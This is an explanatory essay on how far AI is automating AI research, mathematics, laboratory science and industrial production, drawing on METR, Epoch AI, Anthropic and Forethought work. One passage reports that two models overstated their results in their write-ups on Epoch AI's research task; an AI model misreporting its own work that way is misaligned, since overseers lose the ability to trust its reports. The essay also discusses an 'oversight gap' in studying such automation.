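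Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 experts they recruited. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, which is a demanding baseline. The comparison directly measures the kind of research taste that matters most when chips are scarce. If the result carried over to real research at a leading company, letting the model choose the experiments would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for them.

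The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Projecting that trend back suggests that the best models were about a third as efficient as the best experts at the start. But eight tasks are a small sample of AI research, and a trend of less than a year could easily change.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) gave two models a harder problem, which was to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI could have invented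 it.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may judge other answers strictly. The experiment is still useful because it separates engineering from research, and the agents managed only the engineering.

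Anthropic had more success using AI to study a problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did by itself and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, and closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies deploy.

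### Why AI can choose experiments well and still fail at research

AI can beat the best of 24 experts at choosing experiments, yet recover only 2% or 15% of the gain from a human invention. This may be partly because the models were different, as Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models that worked on Epoch AI's problem without knowing the answer. But there are also good reasons why someone could do well on one test and badly on the other.

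Choosing an experiment means picking the most informative option for an existing question, while inventing a method requires an idea that may not be among the options. If a researcher can rank a hundred ideas perfectly but the one that works isn't on the list, the ranking only helps the researcher discard those hundred with less effort.

A clear score makes research easier for AI. The agents in Anthropic's safety experiment could check at any time how much of the gap they had closed, and a model that is speeding up training code can time how long the code takes to run. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the final test was whether experienced researchers accepted the work, which an agent can't check over and over as it goes.

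Yet a score can't be the whole explanation, because researchers can measure the gain from a new training method too. The human work that the AI was compared with probably matters as well. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents competed with two people who had about a week. Epoch AI's models competed with a method that its inventors had presumably worked on for longer, and that Epoch AI chose because it was good. Most human attempts to invent a training method would also compare poorly with one of the successes.

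Longer projects also give errors more time to build up. If a researcher makes the right choice 95% of the time, a project that needs 20 right choices will succeed only 36% of the time. Good researchers improve those odds by noticing mistakes and going back to fix them. A model that overstates its results is likely to miss signs of a mistake and build on a false finding.

How much these failures matter depends on how AI progress usually happens. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. AI is already good at much of that work. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up research a great deal while still failing tests of originality like Epoch AI's. But if the rare ideas account for most of the long-run gains, further acceleration would eventually depend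 on people coming up with them.

Either view is compatible with what METR found, since the people at Anthropic can supply the ideas. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. A superhuman AI researcher needs those skills, unlike an automated coder.

### How the measurements can mislead

Surveys are easy to run and can cover parts of research that no benchmark tests, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR reviewed the evidence in a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that the company's staff survey was little help in judging the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

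Even an accurate estimate of how much faster researchers work with AI may overstate how much it helps them. A researcher who uses AI to make ten charts in the time that one used to take is working ten times as fast, but the other nine charts may be worth very little. A randomised trial would be more reliable, because it could compare the same kind of work with and without AI. But the people who depend on AI most, whose uplift matters most, may refuse to take part if they might have to work without it.

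Another problem with counting code is that AI now writes nearly all of it. Once AI's share passes 80%, it can't rise much further, however much the models improve. The share also doesn't show whether AI chose what the code should do.

A capability index avoids these problems by measuring the models that come out of the research. But it reflects everything that affects those models, so it can't separate AI's help from better hiring or management. Benchmarks also saturate as models approach full marks and further improvement no longer shows, which METR notes is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. And an index can only compare the present with the past, while measuring AI's effect requires knowing how fast research would be going today without AI. If the earlier period was unusually slow, as METR thinks it may have been for Anthropic, a return to normal will look like acceleration.

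#### Listing the tasks

Another approach is to list all the tasks that AI researchers do and rate how much of each one AI has taken over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation. The job in O\*NET closest to an AI researcher has vague tasks, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for problems.

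It rated each task from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

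A list like this would show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which it misses. But the ratings are subjective, and an average could be misleading. If AI fully automated 59 of 60 tasks and the last one took up half of researchers' time, the average rating would be close to 5, but research would be at most twice as fast.

The list also describes how people do research today. Epoch AI points out that AIs might not need to do some of these tasks, such as summarising the main findings in a memo for colleagues. New tasks might appear, and AI might make progress by methods that look nothing like human research.

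#### Metrics that companies could track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of metrics that cover the effects of automation as well as its extent, including whether people can still oversee the research. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow the gap by checking other AIs' work, or widen it by producing more code and experiments than anyone can review.

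Companies already have the data for some of these metrics. Each one, however, could change for reasons that have little to do with automation:

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | The company spends more on computing relative to staff | Chips have become more expensive, or training runs have grown |
| Number of researchers | Progress continues with fewer people | The company has moved people to other work |
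| How researchers spend their time | They write less code and review more | They have new duties, or record their hours badly |
| Distribution of compute | More chips run AI agents | The agents waste compute on poor experiments |
| What AIs have permission to do | AIs can act without asking a person | The company has become careless, or the AIs rarely use the permission |

Continued hiring can also lead people to underestimate how much of the research AI does. A fast-growing company may keep hiring researchers even as AI takes over most of the work researchers used to do.

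Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and they recommend using several together. For example, if a company began using AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI-generated work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

They suggest that companies report the more sensitive figures confidentially, to governments or auditors. This can be difficult. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of compute relatively straightforward to track.

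### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for dramatically faster progress, so the company has to decide from this uncertain evidence whether the threshold has been met. Its answer changed quickly over successive statements in 2026.

In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research in any field. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

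METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated.

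In the private version that METR read, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

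That seems right. Both descriptions are accurate, but the uncertainty was too large for anyone to tell 1.97 from 2.03, and a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

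In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the wording of the policy and argued that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

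The policy allows this, since the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. It isn't clear that observation could have settled the question. METR's benchmark estimate is slightly below 2x, but its interval extends well to either side. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. Some of METR's earlier period may have included such help, which would make the true increase larger. If Anthropic had a slow patch in those years, its fastest earlier pace was higher than the average, and the increase under the policy's test would be smaller.

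The policy also does not require AI to have caused the whole doubling. The 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI is therefore no reason to think Anthropic falls short of the threshold, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Relying on expectations makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, especially when the company keeps its forecasts secret. But if Anthropic waited for a clear measurement, it might need several more generations of models before it could be confident that the pace had doubled, and by then those models would be doing more of the research.

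## Automating scientific discovery, from theory to robot laboratories

AI companies can automate much of their research because nearly all of it happens on computers. Other sciences vary in what they require. A mathematician can prove a theorem by reasoning alone, a chemist simulating a reaction also needs computing power, and a chemist testing whether a new compound is stable has to make some. Karnofsky's PASTA covers all of this work, but some parts could be automated years before others.

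The main reason is that ideas are easier to test in some fields than in others. In mathematics and in the search for better computer programs, Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a computer can check a candidate answer at almost no expense, often immediately, so AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

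### Mathematics and theoretical physics

The LessWrong writer djbinder tried to measure how far AI has changed mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year. The recent annual rate is 16 times that record. At that rate, the remaining problems would be resolved in about another year, though they are presumably harder.

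Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching through cases, made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Counts like this can overstate recent progress. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a well-known list of questions posed by Paul Erdős changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list. Such an oversight is less likely for the most-discussed problems because many people would have been looking for a solution. However, how often a problem is mentioned doesn't show how much its solution matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) relies on mathematicians' opinions to judge importance, and describes AI's contributions by July 2026 as already significant.

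People did surprisingly little in some of these cases. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an early version of Astra found its results using computing that would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices for its Sol model, and people then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers. AI agents have also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Some people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise.

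However, mathematicians had already chosen the problems and stated them precisely. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are now mining. If AI cannot replace them with equally fruitful ones, part of the present rate of discovery may be temporary.

Mathematics has passed the adequacy threshold by Cotra's removal test, since AI agents could go on proving theorems if every mathematician stopped work. It may also have passed parity for problems that someone has already stated. It's harder to say whether the field would stay interesting without people.

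Theoretical physics shows the same gap more clearly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 calculations that specialists contributed from current research. To the best of the researchers' knowledge, nobody had published the answers. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less. For one problem, the agent had to find a paper about black holes, adapt its equations from five dimensions to four, write a program to solve them, and calculate when a particular change would happen. This took one of the paper's own authors about a day.

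GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions. Without web access, it got 46 right. Each agent attempted the set only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%.

Most of the problems required known techniques and little originality. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to build a theory, decide what to ask of it, and turn the question into a calculation before there is anything to check. In their experience, agents are poor at giving up on a problem that is too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues could not measure this, and other physicists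 may have had better luck. But this weakness would explain why agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026, even though they had made several in mathematics. Mathematics has many famous questions whose answers a computer or another mathematician can check. The great questions of physics are vaguer and often need new observations to settle them.

### When a computer can replace an experiment

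Some questions about the physical world need no new experiment because scientists already know the relevant equations or have enough data. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* concerned air or water flowing over a flat plate. The equations for this flow are well known, so an agent can simulate it.

Laboratory data on protein structures were good enough to train AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that experimental methods would have taken about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. They add that experiments still give more detail about some properties that matter for drugs.

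Scientists have neither the equations nor the data to predict how a new kind of drug will affect the human body over several years. AI might eventually build a good enough model, but someone would have to collect much of the data first. For such questions, the threshold for automating discovery depends on how fast AI can run experiments as well as on how well it reasons.

### Inside a robot laboratory

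Ross King, a computer scientist, developed the idea of a robot scientist that runs the whole cycle of research. The first, Adam, began work at the end of 2005 on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes, because it carried out reactions that needed them, but didn't know which genes produced them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how Adam looked for the genes:

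1. Adam forms a hypothesis. It finds genes that produce the enzyme in other organisms and searches for similar genes in yeast. A close match is a candidate.
2. It chooses an experiment. If the candidate gene does produce the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond differently to certain nutrients. Adam uses a model of yeast's chemistry to choose the nutrients, and plans to grow yeast with and without the gene, and with and without each nutrient.
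3. Robot arms and pumps combine the yeast and nutrients in small wells on plastic plates, then move the plates to incubators.
4. Instruments measure how cloudy each well is over time, which shows how fast the yeast is growing.
5. Adam tests whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. It then updates its model of yeast, and the cycle can begin again.

Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it formed about 13 enzymes. People checked three of those by hand and found support for six more in the literature. They also supplied the yeast strains and other materials.

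Adam reached one wrong conclusion. The yeast without the candidate gene grew as Adam had predicted, so Adam concluded that the gene produced the enzyme. But the gene helps to regulate the yeast's metabolism, which could also explain the result. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so running more experiments would not have led Adam to this explanation.

Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day, but each typically took four days. If every experiment depended on the result of the last, it could complete only about 90 in a year. A more intelligent version of Adam might need fewer experiments, but it couldn't make yeast grow much faster.

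King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs by testing some compounds, learning which chemical structures seemed to work, and using that to choose what to test next. Economic modelling in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* suggests this was more economical than standard screening. According to *Genesis* (2024), Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant ones. That is an early step towards a treatment, and Eve could not find out whether triclosan would cure anyone.

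#### The dispute over A-Lab

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes how it combines robots with databases of calculated properties and recipes learned from published papers. The robots mix and heat the ingredients. A-Lab then identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays, and tries another recipe if the target compound is missing.

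Over 17 days in 2023, A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds and produced 41 new ones, according to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*. Other scientists then questioned whether A-Lab had identified the compounds correctly and whether they were new.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) conceded part of this. They had meant that the compounds were new to A-Lab's prediction system, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. When they checked the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. That lowers the success rate from 71% to a little over 60%, which is still impressive for 17 days of work.

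The loss of novelty matters more than the lower success rate. A laboratory that can make known compounds from new recipes is useful, but it has not yet shown that it can discover materials. The dispute also took more than two years to settle. As robot laboratories produce results faster, checking them may take up a growing share of scientists' time.

### Language models in the laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a laboratory in Boston where GPT-5 chose the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues wanted to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). The method uses a mixture of DNA, cell contents and many other ingredients that affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to guess.

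GPT-5 proposed recipes, and software rejected any that the robots could not carry out. The robots made tiny samples of each remaining recipe, left them for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed, since the test protein was fluorescent. GPT-5 analysed the results and proposed the next batch. In six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The cheapest recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and the yield per litre was 27% higher.

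Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, as well as preparing and loading the chemicals and buying ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Early on, repeats of the same recipe gave very different results. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, and the staff reduced the variation by diluting some ingredients and changing others that were forming solid particles. They also tested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes, and the $422 figure comes from tubes of that kind.

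It isn't clear how much GPT-5 contributed to the improvement. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had access to the internet, tools for analysing data, and the paper describing the previous record, but people had also just improved the DNA and the cell contents. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, warns against giving AI all the credit. Researchers could test how much GPT-5 mattered by repeating the work with an ordinary optimisation program choosing the recipes.

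OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other proteins either. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six, and a second test detected nine.

King's group has since added language models to Eve and returned to yeast. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines language models with logical rules and automated equipment that grows cells and measures their chemistry. The rules help because language models often make logical mistakes. Ievgeniia Tiukova, a member of the group, says in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) that the system has generated new scientific knowledge. King says people are still essential for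 setting priorities and judging what findings mean.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, ranks such systems from level 0 to level 5 by how much they do without people. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments and learns from them, but people set the question and the range of experiments. At level 4, it forms its own smaller questions within a broad field, and at level 5, it decides which problems are important. The GPT-5 laboratory comes close to level 3. Two other recent systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, form hypotheses across much more of biomedicine but lack a fully automated laboratory to test them. No system yet combines their breadth with automated experiments, and King considers this the main problem left to solve.

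### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can match human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the changes from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, with the first non-stop flight across the Pacific in 1925 and the Moon landing in 1929.

Their argument rests on how fast AI research effort is growing. They estimate that the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, better AI models and more computers to run them were together increasing AI research effort about 25-fold a year. As long as AI does little of the world's research, this growth adds little to the total. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

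The estimate of how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade uses the same equation that economists apply to software progress, with the level of technology in place of software efficiency. It sets λ, which describes how much extra researchers add, at 0.75, and β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort would first have to jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times. Easy ideas would then run out ten times as fast, so effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. In total, effort would have to increase roughly 600-fold.

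In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software intelligence explosion, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That compounds to about ten-millionfold in a decade, which by their equation would produce more than 300 years of progress.

#### What thinking can't replace

This calculation leaves out the equipment and physical work that experiments need, which MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise would not grow nearly as fast. When they add these, thinking accounts for 70% of research and physical inputs for 30%. With no growth in physical inputs, the required increase in thinking rises from about 600-fold to about 7,000-fold. They round this up to 10,000, still far below ten million.

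But this version assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and experiments, meaning that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited thinking would be equivalent to at most 3.3 times today's research effort. Technology would grow only about 2.5 times as fast at first, and more slowly as ideas became harder to find. The dispute over computing power in AI research also depended on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for science done by machines.

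In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable case, in which AI researchers finish all the work that can be done in parallel and are left with experiments that must be done in sequence. A ten-millionfold increase in effort would then make technology grow about 13 times as fast. This estimate ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When MacAskill and Moorhouse account for that, they admit that "the case no longer seems clear".

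They nevertheless think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One of their reasons is that overall progress is an average, so fields that need few experiments could make up for slow ones. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and simulation might advance enough. That may be true of the average, but their list of the last century's advances includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and new strains of crops. A century of progress without anything like these would change daily life much less.

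A better reply is that AI could get far more out of each experiment. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments and analyse old data that nobody has had time to study. The GPT-5 laboratory's schedule suggests plenty of room for improvement. Its six rounds took six months, although six 20-hour incubations in a row would take only five days. Some of the remaining time was probably unavoidable, since the robots had hundreds of plates to process, but the last three rounds took only two months.

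Instruments are harder to replace. Better analysis can find more in a particle collider's data, but reaching energies beyond what its magnets were built for requires building a new collider. King notes that today's systems rarely invent new experimental technologies, though this could change as AI improves.

The need for practical skill may also hold research back, and much of that skill is hard to write down. King thinks people still have a better feel for experiments than machines do. At Ginkgo, staff had to test by hand whether the chemical solutions formed solid particles and whether the machines dispensed them accurately. The title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests that round-the-clock laboratories still need people to fix problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move from thinking to running experiments, perhaps with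 AI managing them, until robots can take over. If researchers now spend a third of their time on physical work, doing it full-time would triple the supply of skilled labour for experiments. This increase could happen only once, however, and some researchers, such as mathematicians, might need time to learn laboratory work.

### A drug that takes ten years

Suppose a company wants a drug that prevents broken hips in old age. Few patients break a hip in any given year, and some side effects might appear only after long use, so the main trial has to treat people for three years. In this invented example, AI does everything except the waiting ten times as fast:

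| Stage | Months today | Unavoidable waiting | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the drug | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 24 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Early human trials | 15 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Main trial | 42 | 36 | 36.6 |
| Analysis and approval | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 120 | 51 | 57.9 |

The project takes a little under five years instead of ten. Even if everything except the waiting took no time, the project would still take 51 months, so by Amdahl's law the speed-up could never exceed about 2.4x. The example is optimistic about AI, because it also assumes that people or robots can recruit patients, make the drug and handle the samples ten times as fast.

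The company could test a hundred drugs at once if it could find enough patients and staff. That would greatly improve its chance of finding a good one in the first 51 months. But parallel testing would not help if each drug had to build on the results of the last trial. Ten such projects in a row would take a century today and more than 42 years with AI. To fit them into a decade, each would have to take a year.

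A shorter measurement would help more. If six months of changes in bone density reliably predicted broken hips, the unavoidable waiting would fall from 51 months to 21. For a familiar kind of drug, AI might be able to show this from old trial records. A drug that works in a new way would probably need at least one long trial to test the prediction and look for late side effects.

Some delays come from institutions rather than biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Governments could choose to shorten delays like that, but they can't speed up three years of treatment.

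### Superhuman science without capable robots

If AI became superhuman at science but robots stayed clumsy, people would still have to do most of the physical work, though AI could give them much better instructions. A cheaper recipe for making proteins works in existing laboratories, and existing factories could produce some new drugs and alloys. Such discoveries could greatly change medicine and materials within a decade, even if long trials delayed the most valuable ones.

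Changes that require a lot of construction would come more slowly. A power station designed by a superhuman AI would still need builders, and AI can't increase their number just by running more copies of itself. Better designs and management would make each builder more productive, perhaps several times over, but how much people could build would still depend on the number of builders.

Superhuman science could probably transform many of the things people make, but not rebuild the physical world within a few years. It might do so indirectly, by helping to develop capable robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design better robots and manage the people who build the first ones. They think growth would be fairly gradual at this stage because it would still depend on human workers.

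## Automated factories and AI that could maintain itself

A company that wants to double its output needs more machines and more people to run them, but only the machines can be manufactured. If robots could do all the mining, smelting, machining and assembly that goes into making a robot, the workers could be manufactured too, and robots would build factories that make more robots.

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that could follow. In its research note on the subject, Davidson and Hadshar imagine many factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole collection can reproduce itself without people, though they don't expect any single robot to build a copy of itself. The chip-production loop is one part of this larger loop, which also has to produce excavators, furnaces and power cables.

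### From directed workers to tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages, beginning with **AI-directed human labour**. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them. AI could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories. None of this requires better robots, so it could start as soon as AI is good enough at thinking.

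They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2x | People whose office jobs AI has taken move into physical work |
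| Total | about 10x | The three gains multiply to 12 |

This is probably too high. Top firms may be ahead partly because they employ better workers, so the gains overlap. Twice as many workers also can't make twice as much with the same machines and materials. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much smaller figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more from its inputs than an average one, and he attributes only about a third of such differences to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Fixing them would raise an average factory's output by about 15%. The two estimates may measure productivity differently, but Binder's figures suggest that a threefold gain from better organisation is optimistic.

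In the next stage, **fully autonomous factories**, robots take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen gradually, with people keeping the tasks where their advantage is largest. Many early robots might be humanoid because most equipment suits human bodies. Later factories could use equipment that doesn't.

The last stage is **nanotechnology**, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are faster to build, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, a rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks. These animals show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence that anyone could design a machine that does so and also builds power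 stations.

Growth could speed up well before then, because goods usually get cheaper as people make more of them. Across the whole economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times. If robots followed that pattern, their growth rate would double after every three doublings in number. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. There would be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years.

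### How fast robots could double at first

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology but plenty of AI to control the machines.

One method estimates how quickly factories could double their capital by comparing what they produce with what they cost. US manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital was worth. Davidson and Hadshar guess that superhuman management could make factories two to four times as productive, cutting the doubling time to a year or less. They think two other corrections matter less. New factories often take more than a year to build, which would slow growth, and the cost of human labour roughly offsets the gain from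 running factories day and night.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes robot makers can use existing factories. A growing robot population would need new ones, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price.

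They trust this method less, and their summary of the results is not quite consistent. The main text of the note gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix concludes with "a few years". Both methods also assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies.

### The growth rate of a fully automated economy

A simple formula shows why automation could change growth so much. Let *K* be the value of all the machines and buildings, *Y* the output they produce in a year after using up materials, and *s* the share of that output their owners reinvest. Let δ be the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital then grows by *sY* and shrinks by δ*K*, so its growth rate is:

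*g* = *sY*/*K* − δ

The doubling time is about 0.69/*g* years. In US manufacturing, *Y*/*K* is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48. If 10% of capital wears out each year and owners reinvest everything, *g* is 0.38 and capital doubles in 1.8 years. If they reinvest only a fifth, roughly the share that Americans do not consume today, investment barely replaces what wears out.

People could reinvest more now, but the new machines would have nobody to run them. Suppose output follows *Y* = *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is machines and *L* is labour. Doubling the machines without adding labour raises output by only 32%, so *Y*/*K* falls from 0.48 to 0.32. After three doublings it is 0.14, and the growth rate has dropped from 0.38 to about 0.04 even with everything reinvested. If robots supply the labour, their owners can double *L* along with *K*, so output doubles too and growth continues at nearly its original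 rate, reduced only by the cost of the robots.

A single ratio for the whole economy doesn't show whether one industry would hold back another. If robots doubled every year and steel every ten years, robot makers would soon run out of steel. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) accounts for this with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to forecast US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

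Binder gives the mathematics in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. If every industry grows at the same rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, then:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The list *x* contains the output of each industry. *A* is a table of the materials and services that each industry uses up, *D* covers the replacement of worn-out equipment and buildings, and *B* covers the capital each industry needs. Everything the economy makes therefore goes into current production, repairs or expansion. Only one growth rate allows every industry to have a positive output, and it is the fastest that the economy can sustain. Binder computes it under several assumptions:

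| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and plants keep their present hours | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Owners pay for robots and computers to replace labour | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Plants run as hard as they could in an emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining needs twice as much capital, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

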